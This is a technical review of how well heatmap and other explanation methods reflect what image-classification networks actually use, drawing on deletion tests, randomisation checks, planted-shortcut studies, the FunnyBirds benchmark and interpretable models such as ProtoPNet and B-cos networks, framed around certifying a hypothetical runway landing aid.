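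Poolpol and colleagues studied a transformer that classifies MRI scans of a single breast as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They had 1,022 scans and kept 116 for testing. They removed patches in steps of 5%, using seven explanation methods and four kinds of removal. The "black" and "white" fillings were more extreme than any value in the test scans, while a third filling used the darkest value in each scan. The fourth kind was blocked attention. These are the deletion areas for a random order and three of the methods (lower is better):

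| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value in scan | White | Blocked attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black filling, the test could hardly distinguish a good heatmap from a random order, and HiResCAM (a variant of Grad-CAM) did slightly worse than random. Guessing among three labels gives an average confidence of 0.33, so the first few black patches had probably ruined the network's prediction, whichever patches they were. With blocked attention, random removal scored 0.512 and the best methods scored 0.336, so the heatmaps clearly contained some information about what the network used.

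Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines the transformer's attention with gradients, lead in every column. They swap first place, but the differences are at most 0.01 and the confidence intervals overlap. These results support a more modest claim than the researchers' conclusion that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the kind of removal. The kind of removal does greatly affect whether the test can separate these two methods from a random order.

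The study also shows that Grad-CAM's lead depends on what a heatmap is supposed to explain. Grad-CAM normally explains one label, such as "malignant", whereas some attention heatmaps show what the network attended to regardless of the label. To compare the two types fairly, Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's heatmaps over all three labels. This raised its deletion area with blocked attention from 0.336 to 0.475, which is worse than plain Attention Rollout's 0.413. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore came from concentrating on one label.

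The results call for caution because the classifier was right only 57% of the time and the study covers one network and one task. Poolpol and colleagues reply that faithfulness concerns the network as it is, however accurate its answers. That is correct, but when a network starts with lower confidence, its score has less room to fall. The published tables also give two values, 0.412 and 0.445, for the same method (GMAR) in what seems to be the same test.

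A larger comparison, *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), applied 13 explanation methods to eight networks, ranging from a conventional convolutional network to several kinds of transformer, using 1,000 photographs. It included a different type of measure, called faithfulness correlation. The tester removes a random set of pixels, adds up their attributions, and records how far the network's score falls. After repeating this many times, she calculates the correlation between the total attributions and the falls. If the heatmap is faithful, removing sets with a high total attribution should cause large falls, so the correlation should be close to 1.

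The average correlations ranged from −0.072 to 0.085, and a statistical test found no evidence that any method was better than another (p = 0.57). The set-up explains much of this. Each set had 224 pixels, less than half a percent of the image, and removing so few randomly scattered pixels may hardly affect the network. The researchers also repeated the removal only 20 times per image. With 20 repetitions, correlations would vary from image to image with a standard deviation of about 0.23 even if attribution and effect were unrelated, and the typical standard deviation in the study was 0.234. They also discarded the signs of the attributions beforehand, so pixels that counted against the label were treated the same as pixels that counted for it.

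The result shows that a widely used score can fail to measure anything useful with nearly standard settings, not that all 13 methods are equally unfaithful. Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to those settings.

Their other faithfulness score, faithfulness estimate, removes 448 pixels at a time and measures how well the attribution given to the removed pixels correlates with the effect of removing them across the steps. It separated the methods somewhat better, but the results changed from network to network. Grad-CAM scored 0.229 on the convolutional network ResNet-50 and −0.093 on the transformer MaxViT-S. Plain gradients scored 0.138 and 0.307. If a company replaces the convolutional network in its landing aid with a transformer, it can't assume that the old evidence about its heatmap method still applies.

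Nishankar and colleagues suggest relying less on removal and more on other tests, including localisation, which measures whether a heatmap falls on the object. Localisation clearly separated the methods, but a high score shows that a heatmap is plausible, not that it is faithful to the model. Rawal and colleagues complain that people often judge image explanations by whether they select the "correct" region, regardless of whether the model used it.

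### Why no heatmap wins every test

The deletion and insertion tests give the most sharply conflicting results. In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared their own explanation method with 14 others on image networks, using ten faithfulness scores. When EfficientNet, a convolutional network, classified retinal scans, occlusion scored far better than Grad-CAM on insertion (0.845 against 0.353, higher is better) but worse on deletion (0.360 against 0.270, lower is better). A developer could therefore cite a genuine score in support of either method. The paper repeats these numbers for a transformer classifying everyday photographs, but they don't match its summary for that network, so this is probably a copying error. In the other four combinations of network and dataset, occlusion also scored better than Grad-CAM on insertion and worse on deletion.

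Part of the explanation may be the filling, but the two tests can disagree even when removal works perfectly. Suppose the landing aid starts from a score of 0.1, adds 0.6 if it sees the approach lights or the threshold markings (either is enough), and adds 0.1 if it sees the centreline. Compare two heatmaps that both rank the lights first:

| Order of importance | Scores during deletion | Area (lower is better) | Scores during insertion | Area (higher is better) |
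|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lights, markings, centreline | 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.62 |
| Lights, centreline, markings | 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.65 |

Deletion gives a better result when the markings are ranked second, because the score collapses only when the lights and the markings are both gone. Insertion gives a better result when the centreline is ranked second, because the markings add nothing once the lights are visible. Each order, or the same order with the lights and the markings swapped, gives the best possible area for its own test, so no single order is best for both.

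Guo and colleagues prove a theorem that seems to contradict this, but its assumption fails for the three-feature network. The theorem states that one explanation would be optimal on all ten of their scores, including deletion and insertion, if there is an attribution whose totals match the effects of removal as well as possible for every choice of regions. In the three-feature network, removing the centreline alone matters more than removing the markings alone, so the centreline needs the higher attribution. But removing the lights and the markings matters more than removing the lights and the centreline, so the markings need the higher attribution. Real networks often have features that can stand in for each other, so the assumption will often fail for them too.

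DeepFaith is a separate network that Guo and colleagues train to produce explanations with high faithfulness scores. It has the best average rank in their comparison, but on the retinal scans with EfficientNet it ranks sixth on insertion, with a score of 0.572.

### Choosing a score, and setting a pass mark

Shanklin and colleagues argue that much of this disagreement comes from the ambiguity of heatmaps, not from measurement error. Everyone agrees that a faithful explanation describes the model's behaviour accurately, but a heatmap doesn't give a precise statement to check. If it highlights the lights, a reader could conclude that the network needs the lights, that the lights alone are enough for its answer, or that removing them would change the score by a certain amount. Deletion fits the first reading, insertion the second, and faithfulness correlation roughly the third.

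Eight existing scores for explanations can be written in a common form with three parts: the altered inputs to compare with the original, the model response that counts in the explanation's favour, and the way to combine the results. Anyone who chooses a score has to justify each part by the explanation's context, which includes the question it answers, the rules that apply to it, and the purpose it serves.

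Their worked example concerns American banks, which must tell rejected loan applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley values, which compare the applicant with an approved reference customer. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this customer should have only just qualified, because the law gives a similar comparison as an example and the applicant needs to know where she fell short. The context doesn't settle how to treat factors that act in combination, though. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 to each factor in the combination, so a letter with two reasons mentions only the late payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either factor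 in the combination would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason in the letter.

The proposal applies quite well to the landing aid. If the company claims that the network will find runways at unlit airfields, the natural comparison is the same scene with the lights off, and covering the lights with a black rectangle is hard to justify. EASA wants explanations to help detect remaining bias, which favours a test of what the network needs. Because the purpose is to prevent accidents, results in the worst conditions matter more than an average over thousands of easy images.

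But a test can be defective whatever its purpose, as in the MRI study, where the test with black filling barely distinguished heatmaps from random orders. Shanklin and colleagues also leave open whether the filling is part of the definition of faithfulness or just a detail of the measurement. Their framework doesn't cover tests like ROAR that change the model.

Before a removal score could be a pass mark, a certification standard would have to fix at least the following:

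- **The removal.** This includes the filling, the size of the regions and the number removed at each step.
- **The output.** For a detector, the standard needs a rule for matching boxes before and after removal.
- **The curve.** A standard could require deletion, insertion or both, over the whole image or only the highest-ranked part. In the MRI study with blocked attention, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout tied on the full deletion curve, but Gradient Attention Rollout led over the first 30%.
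- **The images.** They should cover the operational design domain, with separate results for conditions such as rain or unlit runways.
- **The explanation method.** The developer should commit to one method and its settings before seeing the results, or she could try twenty and report the winner.

The standard would also need a baseline, because the area depends on the network as well as the heatmap. For the earlier networks that SHAP couldn't distinguish, a perfectly faithful heatmap gets a deletion area of 0.65 if either the lights or the markings are enough, and 0.35 if both are necessary. A fixed limit of 0.5 would fail the first heatmap because of the network, even though the heatmap is perfectly faithful. It would help to compare each heatmap's area with the areas from removing parts of the same image in random order on the same network. This would also show when a test can't distinguish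 the heatmap from a random order.

A pass mark would also give developers a target. Schinagl and colleagues train an explanation network to do well on deletion and insertion directly, by replacing the ranking step with a smooth approximation that training can adjust. This is sensible if the test measures faithfulness, but otherwise the network may learn which pixels to black out to confuse the landing aid most quickly. Schinagl and colleagues guard against such pixel-level shortcuts, for example by ranking larger regions during training and varying their size. An assessor could make the test harder to exploit by adding a second kind of removal that the developer hadn't trained for.

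The pass mark is the hardest thing to choose. With blocked attention, the best heatmaps in the MRI study had a deletion area about a third lower than random removal. An assessor can't tell from this whether the heatmaps would have exposed a network that relied on, say, a mark at the edge of the scan. Finding out would take experiments with known answers, which benchmarks such as FunnyBirds attempt with artificial images.

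## Experiments in which the right explanation is known

When a heatmap does poorly in a removal test on ordinary photographs, the tester can't tell whether the heatmap is wrong or the filling confused the network. Researchers can avoid this problem by building the data or the model so that they know something about what the network relies on before they compute a heatmap. For example, the landing aid's developer could train one network to rely on the approach lights and another on images in which the lights are on or off at random, then check whether a heatmap method highlights the lights only for the first network.

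*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, a 2022 review of ways to test explanations, describes the purest version of this kind of experiment as a "white box check". The tester trains a model simple enough to read, runs the explanation method as if the model were opaque, and compares the result with the model's known reasoning. Nobody can read a deep vision network like that, so testers use partial knowledge of the network, such as that it has learned nothing, that it relies on a planted mark, or that it needs certain parts of an object.

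### Networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a trained network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether they do by replacing a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output back towards the image, and recomputing the heatmaps after each step.

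In a second test they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a seven might carry the label "two". They trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of these labels, although it could only guess on new images. Its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's output by Grad-CAM's. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values at every ReLU on the way back to the image, which gives unusually crisp pictures. Those pictures hardly changed when the weights became random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks outlines without a neural network. If the landing aid's developer used this method, she might get a sharply outlined runway from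 an untrained network.

In the Integrated Gradients heatmap of a small bird, the bird's shape was still recognisable after several blocks of layers had been randomised. But the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the label, were scrambled almost immediately. An assessor looking at a heatmap without signs could easily miss this change.

The result for Grad-CAM also depends on how one measures change. By SSIM, a standard score for how similar two images look, Grad-CAM's heatmaps for one large network stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

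### Objections to the randomisation test

Similar heatmaps don't always mean that the method ignores the network, because the choice of task can confound the comparison. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image. A trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the digit, so even a good method could give similar heatmaps for the two.

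They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should respond to different things than a random network does. In one task, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object that was on a list, which included espresso. The network reached about 77% accuracy. In their examples, Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for this network, but both objects for a random one. It also passed a test on digits with an added rectangle or circle, highlighting either the digit or the shape depending on which one the network had learned to classify.

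These examples show that Guided Backpropagation doesn't ignore the network entirely. They are also closer than the original test to what an assessor needs to know, because they test whether the method can show which of two visible objects matters. However, the espresso and the baboon came from separate photographs paired at random, whereas approach lights and runways usually appear together. A few clear examples with unrelated objects can't show that the method would separate the lights from the runway.

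*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from a conflict between tests. Guided Backpropagation did badly under randomisation but clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients in a removal test that replaced image patches with blurred ones. So did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the removal test has faults, but they also found two problems with randomisation.

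One is that noise does very well. SSIM compares matching patches $A$ and $B$ of the heatmaps before and after randomisation. It multiplies a factor for their average values by a factor for their patterns, which is

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B) + c}{\mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) + c}$$

where $c$ is a constant. If a "heatmap" is just random noise, the covariance is about zero, so this factor is tiny and the two pictures count as very different. The noise passes the test, although it contains no information about the network. Plain gradients are noisy too, which may be part of the reason they do so well.

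The other problem is that the network may keep some of its behaviour after randomisation. ResNets have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. Randomising one late layer of a ResNet-34 left its scores for the 1,000 possible labels strongly correlated with the original scores. The heatmap hardly changed either, as a faithful heatmap should in that case.

Strong signals also tend to survive in networks without skip connections. Suppose a unit with random weights receives two groups with the same number of signals, and every signal in one group is at least ten times as strong as any in the other. A theorem in the same paper shows that the probability that both groups contribute positively and the weaker one contributes more is at most about 3%. So the image regions that produced strong signals in the lower layers usually still matter when the upper layers are random.

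Neither reply rejects the requirement that an explanation must depend on the model. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a heatmap at all, but can't rank the methods that pass. People still read more into a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, takes large changes under randomisation as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". That doesn't follow, because noise would change just as much.

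Newer versions fix some of this. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which deals with remote-sensing images, uses one that measures how much more complex a heatmap becomes when the network is fully random:

$$\frac{\xi(\text{random network}) - \xi(\text{trained network})}{\xi(\text{trained network})}$$

Here $\xi$ is the complexity of the heatmap. Pure noise is equally complex in both cases, so it gets a score of about zero rather than the highest score. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, also lists an opposite test, in which the tester shifts the input and adjusts the network to keep its behaviour the same. Any change in the heatmap is then a fault.

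Randomisation tests also work for networks that output boxes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both original tests to trained detectors. The tests are easy to run, so certification could require them as a first step. A developer whose heatmaps don't respond to randomisation would need to explain why, but a pass is almost no evidence that the heatmaps would expose a reliance on approach lights.

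### Planted shortcuts

A test for shortcuts has to use networks that have them. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted three kinds of shortcut in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. For the hand X-rays, the network had to sort patients into five age groups, and the researchers added the tag to the training images of every child in the pre-puberty group.

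They then checked that the network had learned to rely on the tag. They took untagged images that the network had assigned to other groups, added the tag, and counted how many it now assigned to pre-puberty. If the share was above 85%, they called the network "spurious", or faulty. For a normal network, the share had to stay below 10% for all three signals and every group.

With both kinds of network available, they could compare heatmaps in ways that are impossible for a real product. The known-signal measure compares a faulty network's heatmap of a tagged image with the ideal one, which would highlight only the tag. The cause-for-concern measure compares a faulty and a normal network on the same untagged image, to imitate someone who doesn't know about the tag. A false-alarm measure checks whether a normal network's heatmap highlights the tag anyway. These are the SSIM values for the hand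 X-rays:

| Heatmaps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on tagged images, against the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on tagged images, against the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty against normal network, untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Faulty network on blurred images, against the blurred area | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

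SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image. As a rule of thumb, the researchers treat a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high.

The heatmaps highlight the tag when the network uses it (first row), but only somewhat less when it doesn't (second row). The first-row results are especially good for Guided Backpropagation, the method that failed the randomisation tests. For dogs, the plain gradient matched the tag better on the normal network (0.76) than on the faulty one (0.71). Average similarities aren't probabilities, so they don't directly measure the strength of the evidence, but an assessor who sees the tag highlighted in such a heatmap has learned very little about whether the network uses it.

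All four methods failed on blur, which isn't surprising because a heatmap can show which area of an image the network used but not which property of that area. Even if a heatmap perfectly highlighted a blurred background, the reader would still have to work out whether the network was responding to the blur, the colour or the objects in it.

The third row is harder to interpret than Adebayo and colleagues suggest. They conclude that heatmaps of untagged images don't reveal the fault. Yet for three of the four methods, the two networks' heatmaps are only weakly similar on the researchers' own scale, so they did change. But an assessor has only one network, with no normal network to compare it with. Two normal networks might also differ this much just because they started training from different random weights, and the tables don't include that comparison. In any case, an untagged image has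 no tag for the heatmap to highlight.

The study also covered two other kinds of explanation. One of them, TCAV, measures how a named concept affects a label. When the researchers tested for the planted signals, it detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. It raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist or the finger joints, the results didn't reveal any planted signal.

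A program that finds candidate concepts by cutting images into segments does not reliably solve this problem. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the images tested and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

The other kind ranks training images by their influence on an output. When the network was faulty and the test image had a tag, more of the top-ranked training images had tags. To find the fault this way, someone has to choose a tagged test image and then notice what the top-ranked training images have in common. The ranking can also mislead people, because with a faulty network more of the top-ranked images came from the correct class, which people usually take as a good sign.

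### What people made of the explanations

Similarity scores might miss something that a person would notice. The researchers therefore asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. They answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some had been told about possible spurious signals and others hadn't. The median answers were:

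| Shown to participants | Not told, normal network | Not told, faulty network | Told, normal network | Told, faulty network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the people who knew what to look for and had TCAV scores rejected the faulty network. The explanations weren't useless to the others. Without a warning, people with heatmaps or TCAV scores gave the faulty network a 3, compared with a 4 from those who saw only predictions, and they still gave the normal network a 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a certification process can't do much with a reviewer who feels vaguely uneasy. (Medians on a five-point scale are also crude, and about a quarter of the participants had no familiarity with machine learning.)

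*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds directly to the study, claiming in its title that some post-hoc explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown shortcuts. Like that study, it compares explanations from spurious and non-spurious models. This comparison can show that the explanations contain information about the fault, but that doesn't mean an assessor with only one network could find the fault without being told what it is.

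An assessor's job is mostly to look for faults that nobody has told her about. If she suspects the hospital tag, she can test for it directly, as the researchers did to verify their faulty networks. Otherwise, the heatmaps can help only if her images include the tag, she asks for an explanation of the label it affects, and she notices the tag.

This makes the choice of images very important. A developer who submits heatmaps for a hundred clean X-rays hasn't shown that the network ignores tags, even if every heatmap highlights bone. The approach lights differ slightly because they are on in nearly all the landing aid's images. The assessor would have many chances to see them highlighted, but she would also have to consider false alarms, since the heatmap might highlight bright lamps whether or not the network uses them.

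### Birds made of separable parts

Planting a shortcut gives the tester one known fact about a network. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) wanted to measure how much each part of an object matters to a network without covering parts of photographs with grey squares. They rendered 50,500 images of cartoon birds from 50 invented species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail, and software can render the same bird again with a part removed, such as the beak.

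A bird without a beak is still unusual, so the researchers also removed random parts from half of the training images. If the remaining parts fitted several species, the network learned to treat all of them as possible answers. Test images with a missing beak therefore resemble the training images, unlike the images with black rectangles used in most removal tests.

To compare different kinds of explanation, they convert each into two simpler things, a score for every part and a list of the parts that count as important. For a heatmap, a part's score is the total attribution inside its outline, and it is important if it has more than a certain share of the whole. They then calculate three scores between 0 and 1:

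- **Completeness** asks whether the list contains enough. The parts on it should suffice to identify the species, the prediction should stay the same if only those parts remain, and it should change if they are removed. Since listing every part would make this too easy, half of the score depends on leaving out parts and background objects that hardly affect the network. (This has nothing to do with attributions that add up to the change in score.)
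- **Correctness** is the closest to faithfulness. The researchers remove one part at a time, record how far the network's score falls, and compare the order of the falls with the order of the part scores.
- **Contrastivity** asks whether the explanation changes with the label. Suppose the bird shares its beak and wings with one other species, and its feet and tail with another. A heatmap for the first species should favour the beak and wings, and one for the second should favour the feet and tail. Guessing gives about 0.5.

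For correctness, suppose ranking the parts by the falls gives wings, tail, beak, feet, eyes, and ranking them by the heatmap gives wings, beak, tail, feet, eyes. The rank correlation $\rho$ is 0.9, so the score is $(1+\rho)/2 = 0.95$. A score of 0.5 means no correlation.

The next table gives completeness, correctness and contrastivity, in that order, for explanations of three ordinary networks. VGG16 and ResNet-50 are convolutional, and ViT-B/16 is a transformer. All three classified at least 98% of the test birds correctly.

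| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.95, 0.67, 0.92 | 0.86, 0.59, 0.98 | 0.88, 0.65, 0.91 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.91, 0.75, 0.93 | 0.74, 0.55, 0.78 | 0.81, 0.70, 0.48 |
| RISE | 0.79, 0.73, 0.83 | 0.70, 0.56, 0.61 | 0.78, 0.79, 0.75 |
| Input × gradient | 0.84, 0.55, 0.69 | 0.58, 0.54, 0.80 | 0.54, 0.51, 0.67 |
| LRP for transformers | – | – | 0.90, 0.74, 0.95 |

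LIME scores 0.86 to 0.91 for completeness, but it has no scores for the other two measures because the benchmark reduces LIME's output to important and unimportant regions.

Most methods are fairly good at finding the parts that matter but much worse at ranking them by importance. The best correctness score, 0.79, corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.58. The correlation for Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 is 0.10. These results give an assessor little reason to conclude that the landing aid relied more on the lights than on the runway because the lights have the brighter colour in the explanation.

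The low scores may partly result from the way the benchmark works. It removes one part at a time, so if the network can use either of two parts in place of the other, both look unimportant. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that scoring parts separately assumes a simplified model that the real network may not match, and that a heatmap may be too crude to describe what the network does.

The completeness scores, however, may be a little too high. The researchers choose the threshold for "important" that best balances listing too much against listing too little. They can do this because they know what removing each part does, which the developer of a real detector usually doesn't know.

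Grad-CAM does very well on VGG16, but on the transformer its contrastivity is no better than guessing. So the choice of network matters here too, even when the birds are the same and the networks are almost equally accurate.

### Models built to be interpretable

FunnyBirds also includes four models whose design is meant to make them easier to explain:

| Model | Accuracy | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
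|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| B-cos network | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| X-DNN | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

BagNet has the best average score of the 24 combinations of model and method. It evaluates small patches of the image separately and adds up the results, so a heatmap is a natural description of what it does. Its high score is probably due more to the model's simplicity than to a better explanation.

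The B-cos network averages 0.82, against 0.81 for Integrated Gradients on an ordinary ResNet-50. The paper describes this as outperforming the competition, but averages shifted by up to 0.039 when the researchers trained a network again as a check. The B-cos network was also more sensitive to background objects than the ordinary one.

ProtoPNet, which compares parts of an image with stored prototypes, did worst. Its correctness of 0.24 corresponds to a rank correlation of −0.52, so the parts it presented as important tended to matter less. Out of 1,000 image patches, only 510 touched the same part of the bird as the prototype they supposedly resembled, and 26.3% touched no part at all. Some of the poor result could come from how the researchers turned prototypes into part scores, and they advise caution in comparing different kinds of explanation. However, patches that contain no part of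 the bird are poor explanations under any scoring method.

Counterfactual explanations had a similar problem. The tested method looks for patches to swap between two images so that the predicted species changes. When the birds differed in about four parts, an average of 2.75 swaps exchanged parts that don't correspond, such as an eye for part of the neck.

Later work uses FunnyBirds to test new methods. *OMENN* (Wróbel, Janusz and colleagues, 2024) rewrites a trained network's calculation for one image as a single matrix whose entries add up exactly to the output score. It reports results competitive with the best existing methods on FunnyBirds and another benchmark. Such tests are still needed because the exact sum, like those of Integrated Gradients and SHAP, doesn't show what the score would be if the beak were removed.

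### From planted causes to a deployed network

Bad results in these experiments are more informative than good ones. If a method can't rank five parts of a cartoon bird, there is little reason to trust its ranking of the objects in a photograph taken from a cockpit. Hesse and colleagues make a similar argument for their benchmark but concede that it lacks many of the difficulties of real images. They tried more realistic backgrounds and textures, which made little difference to the results, but the objects were still birds with five distinct parts.

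A good result might not carry over to real networks. The planted shortcuts were unusually strong, because a network counted as faulty only if the signal changed more than 85% of its answers. The landing aid might rely on the lights only in mist. Or the lights might change 30% of its answers, in which case it would be neither faulty nor normal by the study's definitions. Real networks may also combine several weak shortcuts, each too faint to stand out in a heatmap.

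The developer can narrow the gap by planting faults in her own training images and using the same type of network as the product. She could vary the strength of the faults, fix the settings of the heatmap software in advance, and give the heatmaps to people who don't know which networks are faulty. This would take many training runs, because the procedure would have to succeed on 59 out of 59 networks with planted faults to show with 95% confidence that it exposes at least 95% of them.

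Even that result would only cover faults like the planted ones. If the deployed network actually relies on the glare of the aircraft's own landing light on wet tarmac, success with approach lights might not predict success with glare. On the same hand X-rays, for example, the plain gradient's similarity to the right answer was 0.65 for the tag but 0.21 for the blur.

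## Vision models built to be interpretable, and analysis of internal concepts

A heatmap method explains a network through a separate calculation, so someone has to check that the explanation matches the network. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2019) proposes avoiding this check by using models whose computation a person can follow. She argues that if an explanation matched the original model everywhere, nobody would need the original. She concludes that a separate explanation must be wrong in some places, and that its reader doesn't know which ones.

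This argument works well against explanations that imitate the model, as LIME does with a small linear model, but less well against a limited, tested claim such as "this network finds no runway when the lights are off". Such a claim can be true even though it leaves out almost everything else about the network.

Rudin also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate. Many models often fit the same data about equally well, and she expects some of them to be simple enough to understand. Most of her evidence comes from tables whose columns have fixed meanings, such as age or number of previous arrests. Individual pixels have no fixed meaning, so an interpretable vision model first has to turn them into something a person can recognise, normally with a deep network.

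### Prototype networks

Rudin's main example for images is ProtoPNet, which she helped to develop and which Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) introduced in *This Looks Like That*. Convolutional layers turn the image into a coarse grid of vectors, one per patch. The network also stores ten prototype vectors for each label. At intervals during training, the procedure replaces each prototype with the closest patch vector from a training image, so there is always a real patch to show the user. For a new image, the network finds the smallest distance $d$ between each prototype and any patch, and converts it into a similarity:

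$$s = \log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. The label's score is a weighted sum of these similarities. If the landing aid worked this way, it could show the pilot's runway beside a stored patch of threshold markings, with a similarity of 3 and a weight of 1.2, and the assessor would know that this match added exactly 3.6 to the score. On photographs of 200 bird species, ProtoPNet lost at most 3.5 percentage points of accuracy compared with ordinary networks built on the same layers.

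A person can follow the sum but not what the distance measures, because the deep network may assign nearby vectors to patches that look unrelated to a person. Each vector can also depend on a much larger area of the image than the patch shown.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the problem in *This Looks Like That... Does It?* They changed a photograph too slightly for people to notice, and a prototype showing a bird's head then matched the bird's belly. Ordinary networks are also vulnerable to pixel changes designed to fool them, but similarity was strongly affected even when the researchers only applied JPEG compression to some of the images. The birds still looked the same to a person. A camera that compresses its images could accidentally cause the same problem in the landing aid.

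The FunnyBirds benchmark showed similar mismatches in unaltered images. An assessor could therefore accept a prototype network's arithmetic but would still have to test what the network scores as similar.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts and then predicts the label from that list alone. For the landing aid, the list might contain threshold markings, a centreline, approach lights and parallel edges. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built one for birds with 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape. An expert can correct a concept and see how the label changes, for example by setting the entry for approach lights to zero if the network predicted lights where there are none.

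Somebody has to label every concept in the training images, which would be a large job for a million approaches. Bottleneck models were also less accurate. An ordinary network identified about 82% of the birds, while a bottleneck model identified about 80% when its two stages were trained together and about 76% when the second stage learned only from the true concept labels.

The last drop is interesting because of a problem called leakage. The first stage usually outputs numbers between 0 and 1 rather than yes or no, and these numbers can carry other information. Suppose the network outputs 0.97 for "threshold markings" when it detects both the markings and the approach lights, and 0.91 when it detects only the markings. A reader sees "yes" in both cases, but the second stage can learn to treat the two values differently, so its answer depends on the lights even if they aren't on the list.

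Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) ask in their title *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* and answer that they often don't. The concept scores in their models carried information beyond the named concepts. Heatmaps for single concepts also failed to pick out the matching part of the image, which suggests that the network inferred, say, a wing colour from the rest of the bird. (The evidence from heatmaps is awkward, because it relies on post-hoc methods to criticise an alternative to them. Repainting the wing and watching the concept score would be a better test.)

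Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 closes most of the hidden channel, and an assessor could reasonably require it. But the network could still output "threshold markings" in response to lamps. The label would then follow from the concepts as documented, but the concepts would be misnamed.

### B-cos networks

B-cos networks change the basic operation of the network instead of adding a readable stage. An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs $x$ by its weights $w$ and adds up the results. In *B-cos Networks*, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022) scale the weights to length 1 and reduce the output when the input and the weights point in different directions:

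$$\text{B-cos}(x;w) = w^{\top}x\;|\cos(x,w)|^{B-1}$$

With $B = 2$, a unit responds at full strength only to an input that matches its weights, which pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in the images. Every layer is then a matrix multiplication whose matrix depends on the input, and the layers collapse into one:

$$f(x) = W(x)\,x$$

The contribution of pixel $i$ to a label is its entry in $W(x)$ times $x_i$, and the contributions add up to the label's score. Computing them requires no baseline or sampling. The pictures are unusually clear, and the three researchers report accuracy on ImageNet similar to that of ordinary networks.

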